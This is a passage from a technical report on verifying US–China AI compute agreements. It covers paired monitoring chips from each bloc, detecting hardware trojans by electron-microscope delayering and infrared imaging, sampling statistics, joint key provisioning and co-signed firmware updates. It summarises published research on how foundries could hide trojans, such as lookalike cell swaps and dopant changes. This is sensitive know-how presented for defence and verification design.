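4. The agency confirms that the two statements are identical and checks each signature with the matching public key.

This arrangement also needs no trusted comparison circuit inside the tap, because the verifier makes the comparison. Aarne and Petrie's version needs an enclosure that both sides trust to protect that circuit, and they suggest nesting several enclosures made by different blocs. In this arrangement, the enclosure only has to protect the chips and their wiring.

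Each chip needs its own direct connection to the data. If the Chinese-made chip passed data on to the American-made one, it could pass on a false copy, and the American-made chip would sign a false statement even though it was working perfectly. Similarly, if the tap's larger processor reports the hash of its own software, malicious software can send both chips the same false hash. Both chips would have to read the software directly from the wires over which the processor loads it.

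The table shows what could go wrong in the Chinese data centre.

| What happens | In the American-made chip | In the Chinese-made chip |
|---|---|---|
| It signs a false statement | The other chip does not sign, so the United States cannot invent a violation | The other chip does not sign, so China cannot invent a clean record |
| It leaks data | Model weights or other Chinese secrets may reach the United States | China gains little, because it already controls the data centre |
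| It stops signing | China can no longer prove that it is complying | The United States cannot tell a breakdown from a cover-up |
| The data centre's staff extract its key | China can forge that signature, and a backdoor in its own chip could supply the other | Little changes, because China could already have kept a copy |
| It shares an exploitable flaw with the other chip | Anyone who finds the flaw may be able to forge both signatures | The same |

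Using a chip from each side stops either maker from forging a report through its own chip. Aarne and Petrie point out that it also lets other countries trust the result without trusting either bloc, as long as the two blocs don't collude. That trust could matter if one side publicly accused the other.

But the pair protects the United States against China no better than a single American-made chip in the same enclosure would. China may control the chip from its own factory, so it needs to defeat only the American-made one, which it has in its own building for months. The Chinese-made chip mainly protects China, by preventing a false accusation. In an American data centre, the roles would reverse.

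Leaks are harder to stop, but the wiring can limit them. The American-made chip needs no direct connection to the outside world. It could pass its signature to the Chinese-made chip, which would check it and send it on at a fixed time, so that the timing carried no information. The signature itself can also leak information, because many schemes include a random number, and a compromised chip could use that number to encode a few secret bits. RSA with fixed padding and a properly generated key avoids this. Each statement then has only one valid signature, so a signature that passes the Chinese-made chip's check has nothing extra hidden in it. Preventing leaks by radio or through the power supply would still require shielding and filters.

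Pairing the chips does not prevent a shutdown. If the device only observes and signs, the two sides lose their reports when a chip stops working, and the agreement would need a rule for what happens next, such as an inspection within a few days. A flexHEG that locks the AI chip whenever the two outputs differ is much more dangerous, because either maker could halt the data centre by making its own chip give a different output. Pairing would therefore give two governments, instead of one, the power to halt the data centre.

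The extra chip should be affordable. As an example, Aarne and Petrie suggest that security costs might rise from 5% to 10% of the price of an AI chip, which they don't consider enough to make the plan unworkable. They also describe a cheaper arrangement for the enclosure, in which each bloc designs the one that protects the other bloc's chips and so has a strong incentive to make it hard to break. They don't recommend this for the guarantee processor, because its designer could plant a flaw that restricted the other bloc's AI chips.

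*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) explores another way to combine chips. A fast chip from an untrusted factory does the work and produces a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed computation, and a slower chip from a trusted factory checks the proof. The paper warns that relying only on the trusted factory could worsen performance or price by orders of magnitude. A root of trust has little need for this method because it is simple enough to make on an old process. The method could be more useful for the larger processor in a tap or a flexHEG. But the proof shows only that the result is correct, and the untrusted chip could still leak the data it processed.

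### One design or two

If both chips in a pair come from OpenTitan's RTL, making them in separate factories protects against an altered mask or a hidden change to the dopants, but not against a flaw in the RTL, which both chips would contain.

Two independent designs would force an attacker to find two flaws. If a hostile team had a one-in-ten chance of finding a usable flaw in each design, and the chances were independent, it would have a one-in-100 chance of breaking both. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because two design teams working from the same specification can misread it in the same way.

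Even this advantage largely disappears when the attacker is a government that makes one of the chips. China could plant a backdoor in its own chip, so it would need a flaw only in the American one, and its chance of success would still be one in ten. A second design helps more against attackers who control neither factory, such as a company that wants to deceive both governments. It also allows the kind of comparison between different designs that exposed GhostWrite.

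Separate designs need less cooperation, since the two sides have to agree only on the connections and the format of the statements. But there would be twice as much code to audit, and each government would have to study new code written by its rival. The existing work on OpenTitan would apply to at most one of the chips.

The two governments might do better to share most of OpenTitan and use different processor cores. The Chinese-made chip could replace Ibex with a small Chinese RISC-V core limited to the same instructions. Auditors could then check each core against the other, and a processor bug would be less likely to affect both chips. A flaw in the shared key manager or cryptographic blocks would still affect both, so auditors could concentrate their joint effort on those parts.

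### Taiwan and the purchasing rules

For now, the stand-alone OpenTitan chip in Chromebooks comes from Nuvoton in Taiwan. According to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025), Nuvoton, a former division of Winbond, has factories in Taiwan and Singapore. Chip companies often send work to outside foundries, so this doesn't establish where the OpenTitan wafers are made.

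Taiwan has the skills for a jointly watched factory, but it would be a difficult place to put one. Beijing claims the island as part of China, and Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons. Chinese inspectors would have to work under the authority of a government that Beijing does not recognise, and the United States would have to worry that a blockade could cut off the supply. Nuvoton may not look independent to Chinese officials, since Nuvoton (2024) describes the chip as the result of years of co-development with Google. Singapore would avoid the recognition problem, and a stockpile would reduce the risk from a blockade, but the two governments would still have to trust the company that ran the factory or watch it closely.

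American purchasing law creates a different obstacle for chips made in China. Starting in December 2027, Section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2023 will prohibit federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC or the Chinese memory companies YMTC and CXMT. The section does not name Hua Hong, but the Defense and Commerce Departments can add companies they find to be connected to the Chinese government.

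This ban would apply to an American agency that bought paired devices containing SMIC chips. China could supply its chips for free under the agreement, though lawyers would have to decide whether the law allowed the agency to buy the rest of the device. American cloud companies that sell services to the government might also hesitate to install the devices. The law provides for waivers, but a later administration could refuse to renew one, so a permanent exemption from Congress would be safer for a monitoring system meant to last many years.

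## Checking that finished chips match the design

Whichever factory makes the chips, both governments will want to compare some of the finished ones with the layout they approved. The most thorough way is to take a chip apart under an electron microscope, which destroys it. The practical alternatives leave the chip working but cannot show individual logic gates. Inspectors can therefore examine a few chips in detail or all of them roughly. How well this protects against cheating depends largely on how many chips a state would need to alter.

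### Taking a chip apart

A chip has a layer of transistors at the bottom and several layers of metal wiring above it. In full delayering, technicians work down from the top, photographing each layer and then removing it to expose the next. This can reveal every wire, but it is slow and expensive.

A quicker method goes in from the back and photographs only the bottom layer. This layer consists mostly of standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each do a simple job, such as inverting a bit. Filler cells occupy the gaps and do nothing. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, used this method on four real chips:

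1. They milled away material from the back of the chip, then used a chemical, choline hydroxide, to etch off the remaining silicon and expose the underside of the cells.
2. A scanning electron microscope took thousands of overlapping pictures, which software stitched into one image.
3. The software read the position of every cell from the layout file and matched these positions to the image. It had to flip the image, because the microscope sees the chip from behind, and correct a slight distortion from the stitching.
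4. It cut out each cell and compared it with what the layout showed there. In filler cells it looked for vias, the small metal plugs that connect transistors to the wiring, because a true filler cell has none. It compared each working cell with another of the same type on the same chip.

The last two steps are impossible with only the RTL, because it doesn't specify which cells the chip uses or where they are. An inspector therefore couldn't tell whether a particular cell belonged where it was found.

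Inspectors also need to know that the layout they compare the chip against is authentic. If the foundry altered the chip and handed over a layout with the same alteration, the two would match. The reference should therefore be the layout file that both governments checked against the netlist and whose hash they recorded. Both governments need access to this file, because one without it would have to trust the other's result.

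Foundries will be reluctant to share layouts, but inspectors can do part of the work without the most sensitive details. The data released with *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, include only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type. With these, inspectors can spot a cell that differs from others with the same label. They would miss a change that the foundry had made inside every copy of a cell, since the copies would still match. They also couldn't check the wiring or the contents of the hard macros. For those, both teams would need the full layout, perhaps on a computer in a room that neither team controls alone.

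### Forty planted changes

The four chips came from Thorben Moos's doctoral research. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody could add a trojan to finished silicon, so Moos altered the layout files. Either way, an inspector has to find where the chip and the file differ. Moos made ten changes to each file. Four made it look as if the factory had put a working cell where the design had filler, and six as if it had replaced one working cell with another. His colleagues then searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were.

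| Process | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The 517 false alarms are few enough for a person to check by hand, and dust or debris caused 161 of them. On the smallest chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells, so Ruhr University Bochum suggests that a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips would improve the results.

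The main constraint is microscope time. The area examined on the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre. The OpenTitan layout described earlier covers 7.28 square millimetres, so at the same speed one microscope would need about 11 days per chip. The earlier example, with 100 altered chips among 10,000, required examining 300 chips, which would take one microscope more than nine years. Two governments could afford ten microscopes, which would finish in about 11 months. Full delayering would take much longer.

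### Cells that look alike

Moos placed his changes at random, but a real saboteur would pick ones that are hard to see. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reused the same images to test how well a saboteur could hide such changes. They located the vias in up to 50 copies of each cell type and combined the results, which removed most of the noise. Then they compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions.

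Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart, but the 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each. The 65-nanometre chip had none, although a few pairs came close. A sharper picture of the same layer would not help much in telling identical patterns apart. Cells were also clearly more similar on average at 28 nanometres than on the older processes, which is another reason to make a shared chip on an older process.

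The team also showed how a saboteur could use these pairs, by swapping a handful of cells for lookalikes in the layout of an Ibex core like Earl Grey's. The altered core let ordinary programs do things reserved for the most trusted software. Nobody has manufactured this core, and the change is crude enough that a test of that restriction would expose it. A saboteur who wanted the change to stay dormant until a secret signal would have to replace many more cells.

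As a defence, designers can tell the synthesis software not to use any cell that has a lookalike. The foundry could still insert one, but it would have to replace a cell that looks different. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine affected cell types from their 28-nanometre design, the chip grew by only 0.013% and used only 0.022% more power. The two governments would need to find the lookalikes only once for each foundry's library.

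Dorschel and colleagues also improved the search for replaced cells. Their software checks whether another type of cell would fit the image better, rather than whether the cell looks wrong. It found all 24 replaced cells in the original experiment, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where bright flaws in the images resembled vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

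Some changes would escape both. A picture of the bottom layer doesn't show an altered wire in one of the middle metal layers, or the changed dopants described in the previous section. Special electron-microscope techniques can make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect these to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. Inspectors could use them only where a few wrong dopants would do the most damage, such as in the random-number generator.

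### Looking through the back of a chip

Examining a chip under a microscope destroys it, so even a perfect microscope can't check the chip that goes into the monitoring device. Very powerful X-rays can map a chip's transistors without damaging it, but they require a particle accelerator the size of a building. Someone could also swap the chip on its way back from there.

Infrared imaging is a much cheaper check. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, which ordinary camera sensors can still detect weakly with their infrared filters removed. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, shone infrared light through the bare backs of chips on their circuit boards and photographed the reflection from the lowest layers of metal.

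Each pixel in his pictures covers between 1.1 and 1.9 micrometres, and the lower figure is about the limit for light of that wavelength. A logic gate in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so individual gates blur together, but larger structures such as memory blocks are easy to count. *IRIS*, a later talk he gave under his nickname, bunnie, estimates that an extra memory or processor would be easy to see and that an addition of 10 to 100 gates would probably be detectable. It also estimates that a change confined to the middle layers of wiring would not show up.

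Infrared imaging can reveal an added block of hidden memory but may miss a single added row. A saboteur could add a few kilobytes that stay switched off until the chip receives a secret sequence, so that no software test would find them. bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) reports that even a basic home setup would reveal such a block on a 22-nanometre chip. Someone inside the foundry might instead squeeze one extra row into an existing memory, and Huang calls the chance of detecting that "a coin toss". One row is enough to hold a copy of a cryptographic key, which is what an attacker would want from a root of trust. The attacker would still have to hide the circuitry that copies the key and sends it out.

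Huang suggests combining infrared imaging with self-tests, in which the chip checks its own logic. A trojan can defeat a simple self-test by supplying the expected answer. But if the answer depends on enough of the chip's internal state, faking it takes extra circuitry, which an infrared image might reveal. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nanometres, but he has not demonstrated this.

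The equipment costs less than €300 for a manual version and about €5,000 for an automated one. The automated version takes less than ten seconds per picture, and one of Huang's composite images used about 200 pictures. At that rate, ten machines running continuously could photograph 10,000 chips in less than a month, so infrared imaging could be used on every chip in a monitoring system.

Infrared inspection works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, so a shared chip would need that kind of package. The package of Huang's own security chip, the Baochip-1x, is meant for infrared inspection, according to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*. Huang also warns in his slides that heavily doped wafers scatter too much light, and he lists Intel and, with a question mark, SMIC as examples. If SMIC's wafers have this problem, it could rule out infrared checks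 on a chip made there, so the governments should test a sample before choosing a factory.

An exposed back also helps an attacker. Fraunhofer AISEC had to etch and mill its way to OpenTitan's silicon before attacking it with lasers, and a bare chip would save a prover some of that work. Huang's method is for people checking whether their own chip is genuine, and he does not consider attacks on a stolen chip. A monitoring chip in the prover's building has to be verifiably genuine and also resist physical attack. One solution would be to take the infrared pictures first and then seal the chip inside a tamper-evident enclosure, but later checks would then require both sides to open the enclosure together.

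### A processor with 4,237 transistors

Another approach is to use a chip so simple that inspectors can understand every part of it. Kütt and Glaser (2019) tried this for arms control in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. They used an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s to build an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result.

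The computer's 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Its 8-micrometre features are several times larger than a pixel in Huang's infrared pictures, and enthusiasts have worked out its complete circuit from photographs. Kütt and Glaser argue that a processor designer in the 1970s would not have planted a backdoor to defeat a warhead inspection that no one had yet imagined. The processor is also so limited that hiding malicious software on it would be extremely difficult.

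A prototype built on a very old processor counts the gamma rays from an object, sorts them by energy into 12 groups, and compares the counts with a stored record from a genuine warhead. In tests with a mock warhead and laboratory radiation sources, it took two to three minutes to detect subtle differences. So a processor this old can do useful verification work when the calculation is simple.

A root of trust needs more than the 6502 offers. The 6502 handles eight bits at a time and runs at 1 MHz, a hundredth of Earl Grey's clock speed, so it would be very slow at the arithmetic for a modern digital signature. It also has no defences against physical attack, and its large features make it easier for a prover to find and read a key. Physical attack matters less in a brief inspection with both sides present than in a device that spends years in a data centre. The argument from age also does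 not apply to new chips, including the 6502s that a company still makes.

Old processors might still do simple jobs beside a root of trust, such as releasing the signed reports at fixed times to prevent leaks through timing. A processor doing this job would need no secret key, and either side could supply the processors from old stock and let the other side take samples apart.

### How many chips to destroy

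The sampling formula in the previous section gives the chance of picking an altered chip, but inspectors must also recognise it. If they destroy a share *p* of the chips, and an inspection finds the change with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* altered chips is approximately

*1 − (1 − pd)<sup>n</sup>*

The earlier version, in which *d* is 1, comes from a footnote where Aarne and Petrie mislabel it as the probability that inspectors sample none of the altered chips.

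| Altered chips | Chance of detection if inspectors destroy 1 chip in 1,000 | Share to destroy for a 95% chance | Same, if each inspection has only a 50% chance of finding the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% | Impossible |

The 50% in the last column matches the result for replaced cells at 28 nanometres, although six cells are far too few to establish a reliable rate. The column is also optimistic because it treats misses as independent, as they would be if dust happened to hide the altered cell. If a factory makes the same lookalike swap in every altered chip, inspectors who miss it once will probably miss it every time, and destroying more chips would not help.

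Inspectors would have to destroy about 2,600 chips out of 10,000 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten altered chips. Making that many extra chips is cheap, but one microscope would need almost 80 years to examine them at 11 days each. Sampling can therefore deter a state from altering a large part of a production run, but it does little to stop a state from altering a few chips for a particular target.

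The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on the attacker's goal. Aarne and Petrie write that breaking limits on AI development would require compromising a large number of flexHEG devices, while extracting a powerful model might take only one. Sampling would therefore protect the verifier against cheating better than it would protect the prover against theft. The verifier would be less safe with network taps, because a data centre might contain only a few dozen and a prover might need to corrupt only some of them.

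### Choosing the chips

Random allocation makes a targeted attack harder. Suppose a data centre will receive 500 of the 10,000 chips and the attacker needs ten altered ones there. If the factory decides where each chip goes, it needs to alter only ten. If somebody else assigns the chips at random after manufacture, each altered chip has a one-in-20 chance of reaching that data centre, so the factory has to alter about 200 to expect ten there. Inspectors then need to destroy only about 150 chips, instead of 2,600, for a 95% chance of catching an altered one.

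The benefit is smaller against a less selective attacker. If the attacker can use any data centre in China, and half of the chips go to China, altering 20 chips would put an expected ten there. Inspectors would have to destroy about 14% of the supply. An attacker who needs only one altered chip somewhere in China could alter two, and inspectors would then have to destroy 78%.

Allocation must also be random, and neither government should control it. The two governments could generate the random numbers jointly, the same way as the shared constant in the earlier example. They must do this after the factory has finished the chips and both sides have recorded them. Otherwise, the factory could use the result to choose which chips to alter. Random allocation does not prevent someone from swapping chips after delivery.

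The other side could also choose which chips to destroy. Otherwise the factory could hand over only clean ones, and any sampling formula would be meaningless. But the other side cannot recognise an altered chip by looking at it, so its chances of picking one are no better than those in the table.

Inspectors gain more if they can choose where and when to inspect. They could take sample chips from working devices in a data centre. Kütt and Glaser describe a similar approach to warheads, in which inspectors supervise the random selection of a genuine warhead, taken directly from its delivery system, as the reference. If a data centre had 40 taps and ten contained altered chips, destroying ten taps at random would give inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip. They would have to suspect the right data centre, though, and the prover would want to wipe each chip's memory before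 giving it up.

The two governments could also keep chips for later inspection. The factory would make chips in pairs, the other side would pick which one of each pair went into service, and both would seal the rest in a jointly guarded store. Each altered chip would have an even chance of ending up there. With ten altered chips, the store would contain at least one of them in all but about one case in 1,000. Inspectors could open the store and examine some of the chips when they became suspicious or when microscopes improved, so a state that altered chips today would risk being caught by better inspection methods later.

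If every chip were also photographed in infrared, a state that altered only a few chips to escape the electron microscope would have to keep each alteration too small for an infrared camera to detect. Dopant changes and lookalike cells are that small. The governments can ban lookalike cells at the design stage, but they would still have no reliable way to detect dopant changes in a handful of chips.

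## Keys, cryptographic algorithms and firmware updates

Even if a chip matches the approved layout exactly, one side could still exploit it. If a Chinese factory loaded the chip's secret keys and kept copies, China could sign false reports on an ordinary computer. If only an American company could sign the firmware, the US government could order it to sign a version that copies model weights. Whoever issues the chips' identity certificates could issue one for a chip that doesn't exist.

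OpenTitan's documentation explains who normally holds each of these powers. We found no published proposal for how two rival states could share them, so we extrapolate the joint arrangements below from OpenTitan's mechanisms.

### Where a chip's first secrets come from

A new Earl Grey chip has no identity until somebody provisions it, usually while testing the packaged chip. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes two methods. In the first, called injection, a factory server generates the secrets and sends them to the chip encrypted. The server keeps its own keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for storing and using keys. In the second, the chip generates its own secrets from its noise circuit and exports only a public key.

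Injecting keys into the chip from a server is faster, but whoever runs the server could keep copies. Having the chip generate its own keys avoids this risk but relies on Earl Grey's closed noise circuit, which a dishonest manufacturer could have made predictable.

OpenTitan does not rely on the foundry or the packaging company to keep secrets, but it assumes that the two won't collude to attack the step in which the server confirms that a chip is genuine. That assumption is reasonable for a commercial product, but a government with power over both companies could order them to cooperate.

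The most important secret is the root key, a random number in OTP memory. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives the first step of the calculation that turns it into an identity, which in simplified form is

*creator root key = KMAC(root key, hardware constant, hash of the ROM, life-cycle state, device number, hash of the OTP settings)*

KMAC is a one-way function based on SHA-3, and the chip derives its first identity key from the function's output. The hardware constant is normally secret too, but it is built into the logic gates, so a shared layout would reveal it to both governments. Only the root key would then protect the chip's identity. Anyone with a copy of that key could calculate the identity key and imitate the chip.

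The two governments could create the root key together. The chip would generate a random number *n*, each government would supply one of its own (*a* and *c*), and the chip would compute

*root key = hash(n, a, c)*

An attacker would then need all three numbers. The calculation wouldn't require new circuits, because it could run in the provisioning software that the factory loads. The server side of that software is already public OpenTitan code.

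OpenTitan's injection method encrypts secrets with a key that the chip generates from its own noise. If China could predict that noise, it could decrypt the American number, which would then add no protection. The American number should therefore reach the chip over a short cable in a room that both sides guard, and they should destroy the sending device afterwards.

### Who vouches for a chip

A verifier also has to know that a public key belongs to a real chip. In OpenTitan, the silicon creator normally signs a certificate for the chip's identity key. The identity key signs a certificate for a second key, which depends on ROM_EXT, and the second key signs one for a third, which depends on the owner's software. The certificates include hashes of the software, according to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, so the verifier can check the whole chain.

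If China alone ran the creator's certificate authority, it could generate a key on a laptop and certify that the key belonged to a monitoring chip. To prevent this, each government could certify every chip's key after both have watched the chip export it. A standard certificate carries only one issuer's signature, so the chip would store two certificates. OpenTitan already lets a chip's owner add a certificate from the owner's own authority. For Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* describes support for several key pairs and more than one certificate authority.

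A monitoring agreement might not need certificate authorities. OpenTitan also allows a chip to sign its own certificate, which the verifier checks against a trusted registry. For 10,000 chips, the registry would be a list of one public key per chip and take up less than a megabyte. Each government could keep its own copy, so neither could add a false chip to the other's list. Either could also stop trusting a chip by deleting that chip's key from its copy.

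### What the creator and the owner can sign

The creator signs ROM_EXT, and the owner signs everything that runs after it. According to OpenTitan, a new owner therefore has to trust the creator but not any previous owner. Trusting the creator is the problem for two governments, because a dishonest creator could sign a ROM_EXT that ignores the owner's rules.

The owner has several keys. OpenTitan recommends the strictest protection for the owner key, which signs a configuration file listing the others. Application keys sign firmware. The unlock key authorises a change of owner or configuration, and the activate key confirms it. To hand a chip to a named new owner:

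1. The current owner signs an unlock command that contains the new owner's public key.
2. The new owner writes its own configuration to the chip and signs it with its owner key.
3. The new owner loads its firmware into the spare half of the flash memory, and the chip tries to start it. If the chip finds no valid firmware there, it starts the old version.
4. The new owner signs an activate command, and the chip locks itself to that owner.

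Each command includes a random number, which the chip replaces after every successful command so that nobody can reuse an old one. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, a separate specification with different key types, also lets the creator approve a new owner, but the creator cannot release a chip from its current owner.

Ownership transfer is mostly a risk in a monitoring device, since anyone with the unlock key could hand the chip to an owner with different software. OpenTitan has a setting that prevents this. When it is on, the chip refuses to unlock, and it accepts a new configuration only if the current owner has signed it and it has a higher version number.

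Another risk is the life-cycle state for chips returned to their maker for fault analysis. Someone with the right token can put an ordinary production chip into that state, although the hardware first erases the owner's software. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a second production state, PROD_END, that does not allow this change. The two governments should probably use PROD_END, even though it would make failed chips harder to investigate.

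### Requiring both signatures

Google presents ownership transfer as a way to move away from co-signing, so that owners control their own updates. Two rival governments would want co-signing, so that neither could update the firmware alone. They would have to share both the creator and owner roles, because if China alone were the creator, it could sign a ROM_EXT that no longer required an American signature on the owner's firmware.

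OpenTitan suggests that an owner could keep its key in an offline hardware security module (HSM) and require several people to approve each use. That works within a company, but if the two governments shared a key, somebody would have to make and guard the HSM, which brings back the original problem of whose hardware to trust.

The two governments could instead split one signing key into two shares, so that neither ever held the whole key. Together they could produce an ordinary signature, so the chip would need no changes. Cryptographers have practical methods for doing this with ECDSA, the elliptic-curve scheme that OpenTitan uses, but it is much harder with signatures built from hash functions.

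The easiest method to audit is to have the chip check two separate signatures. The newest description of OpenTitan's secure boot has a similar scheme, in which ROM_EXT needs a valid ECDSA signature and, unless the chip's OTP settings disable the second check, a valid post-quantum ML-DSA signature. But these two signatures protect against the failure of one algorithm, and a single organisation can hold both keys, whereas a shared chip would need signatures from both governments.

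ROM_EXT checks the owner's firmware, so engineers could update ROM_EXT to require the second government's signature on that firmware. The boot ROM checks ROM_EXT, so they would have to change the boot ROM before manufacture to require both governments' signatures on ROM_EXT. Either government could later prevent further updates to ROM_EXT by destroying its own signing keys, but nobody could then repair a flaw in it.

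Both signatures would be necessary even in a device with a chip from each side. Otherwise the United States could update the American-made chip to look for model weights, and China would have to rely entirely on the wiring to stop the weights from leaving.

Requiring two signatures does not stop an operator from reinstalling old firmware with a known flaw, because the old signatures are still valid. For such a rollback, the operator might only have to damage the newer copy in flash so that the chip starts the older one. The chip therefore stores a minimum version number and refuses to run firmware with a lower one. An OpenTitan owner can reset this number through the configuration file, so both governments would have to sign that file too. The key manager can also refuse to give old software the keys to data that newer software encrypted.

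### One update and one refusal

Suppose that network taps in a Chinese data centre run version 7 of the shared firmware, and engineers have written version 8.

1. Both governments review the source code, build the firmware separately and confirm that their files match.
2. They check the header, which gives the version number, and reject any restriction to particular chips unless it is for an agreed repair.
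3. Each government signs the firmware with a key that it keeps offline.
4. The Chinese operator loads version 8 into the spare half of each tap's flash memory and restarts the tap. ROM_EXT checks both signatures and the version number.
5. The new software changes the chip's attestation key. The American agency sends a random number and receives a signed statement, along with a new certificate containing the hash of version 8. It compares this hash with its own.
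6. Once every tap is working reliably, the firmware asks ROM_EXT to raise the minimum version to 8. Version 7 will no longer start.

Suppose someone discovers that version 8 lets the operator delete log entries without leaving a trace. The United States prepares version 9, but China refuses to sign it. The taps keep running version 8, and their signatures remain valid. The American agency's only option is to stop accepting reports from version 8, perhaps after a two-week deadline. The agreement would need to specify what replaces those reports, such as visits by inspectors.

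The United States might also delay its signature, for example to exploit a flaw in version 8 that leaked model weights. China would therefore need the right to disconnect the taps for a short time, with inspectors present so that it couldn't cheat while the taps were off.

The two governments could do some of this planning in advance by signing, with each release, a second, much simpler program that records only the volume of traffic. The operator could switch to it without a new signature, and the tap's next report would show the switch. The simple program would need the same version number as the main release, or the chip would reject it as a rollback. Aarne and Petrie similarly discuss a baseline set of rules as a fallback for flexHEGs.

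Firmware that expires, as in the flexHEG proposal, would be a poor way to force agreement, because either government could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign an update.

### Revoking keys

Baker and colleagues point out that a hardware designer usually has the authority to sign firmware updates. They argue that if the designer is untrusted, the other side needs a secure way to revoke the designer's keys. Revocation also limits the damage from a stolen key. If China stole the American signing key, it would hold both keys and could approve any firmware.

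Earl Grey has four slots for ECDSA boot keys and four for keys of the post-quantum scheme SLH-DSA, according to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. A slot can go from blank to provisioned to revoked, but never back. The first slot of each type is for testing, which leaves three for production. If two governments each wanted a key and a spare, they would need four production slots of each type. An extra pair of keys, one of each type, takes 108 bytes of OTP memory, so engineers could easily add a pair before manufacture.

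OpenTitan's documents are inconsistent about whether keys can be revoked on chips already in use. *Root Keys in OTP* allows key slot states to be changed in the field, but according to the secure boot description, marking a stolen key as invalid protects only chips made later. A shared chip would need a way to revoke keys in the field.

Each government should be able to revoke its own keys without the other's consent, because a government that had stolen a key would be unlikely to agree to its revocation. Neither should be able to revoke its last key, because the chip would then no longer start. A Chinese operator could block a revocation command on its way to a tap, so the American agency would have to reject the tap's reports until the tap confirmed the revocation.

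### Agreeing on reference measurements

Attestation works only if the verifier knows which hashes to expect. The hardware designer would normally supply these reference values, but Baker and colleagues suggest a method for cases where the verifier doesn't trust the designer. The verifier and prover would jointly emulate a compliant start-up on hardware that keeps the prover's code confidential, and record the results.

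A shared root of trust doesn't need joint emulation, because both governments can build its public firmware and calculate the hashes themselves. Joint emulation would be more useful for an AI chip whose firmware or software the prover wants to keep secret.

The reference values should also cover the chip's OTP settings, which control, for example, how it responds to a tamper alarm. OpenTitan's attestation identity depends on a hash of these settings. If both governments check the settings at the factory and record the resulting public key, a later change to the settings should produce a key that is on neither government's list. The governments would have to decide whether the hash includes the record of revoked keys. If it does, every revocation will give the chip a new identity that both governments must add to their lists.

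A measurement taken at start-up cannot detect later changes to the firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to confirm that approved firmware stays in place on AI chips, including a counter that increases whenever the hardware runs without that firmware and queries sent at random times that require very fast answers. A root of trust could use either method, but the queries are easier to add because the agency already sends random numbers.

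### Chinese and international algorithms

Chinese rules require many official and critical systems to use state-approved cryptography, which in practice usually means SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. OpenTitan lists American and European certification schemes among its targets, but no Chinese one. The table shows what adding the Chinese algorithms to Earl Grey would require.

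| Task | OpenTitan's algorithm | Chinese algorithm | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing reports and checking firmware | ECDSA | SM2 | A new program for the big-number accelerator |
| Hashing firmware | SHA-256 | SM3 | Software, or a new circuit for speed |
| Encrypting data | AES | SM4 | Software for light use, or a new circuit with protection against power analysis |
| Deriving keys, hashing the ROM and checking life-cycle tokens | Functions from the SHA-3 family | Probably a construction based on SM3 | New circuits |

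SM2 should be the easiest to add. Its elliptic curve uses 256-bit numbers, like the P-256 curve that OpenTitan already supports, and the two curves' equations differ only in their constants. The accelerator is programmable, so engineers could adapt its P-256 program and test it again for leaks.

SM3 closely resembles SHA-256 and would run acceptably in software. If it took 50 to 100 clock cycles per byte, Earl Grey could hash a 500-kilobyte program in a quarter to half a second. SM4 is harder to run safely because ordinary software would leak information about the key through the chip's power use, and software protected against this leakage would be much slower. RISC-V's standard extensions include optional instructions for SM3 and SM4, but engineers would have to add them to Ibex and repeat part of the formal proof.

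Software cannot replace the functions in the last row. For example, OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* explains that the hardware hashes each life-cycle token before comparing it with the stored value. Chinese officials might allow an exception for these functions because they run inside the chip, but it is unknown whether they would.

There appears to be no estimate of the cost of supporting both suites in OpenTitan. Doing so would probably take little extra silicon, except for a well-protected SM4 circuit. The larger expense would be auditing the additional code and repeating the laboratory attacks on each new algorithm.

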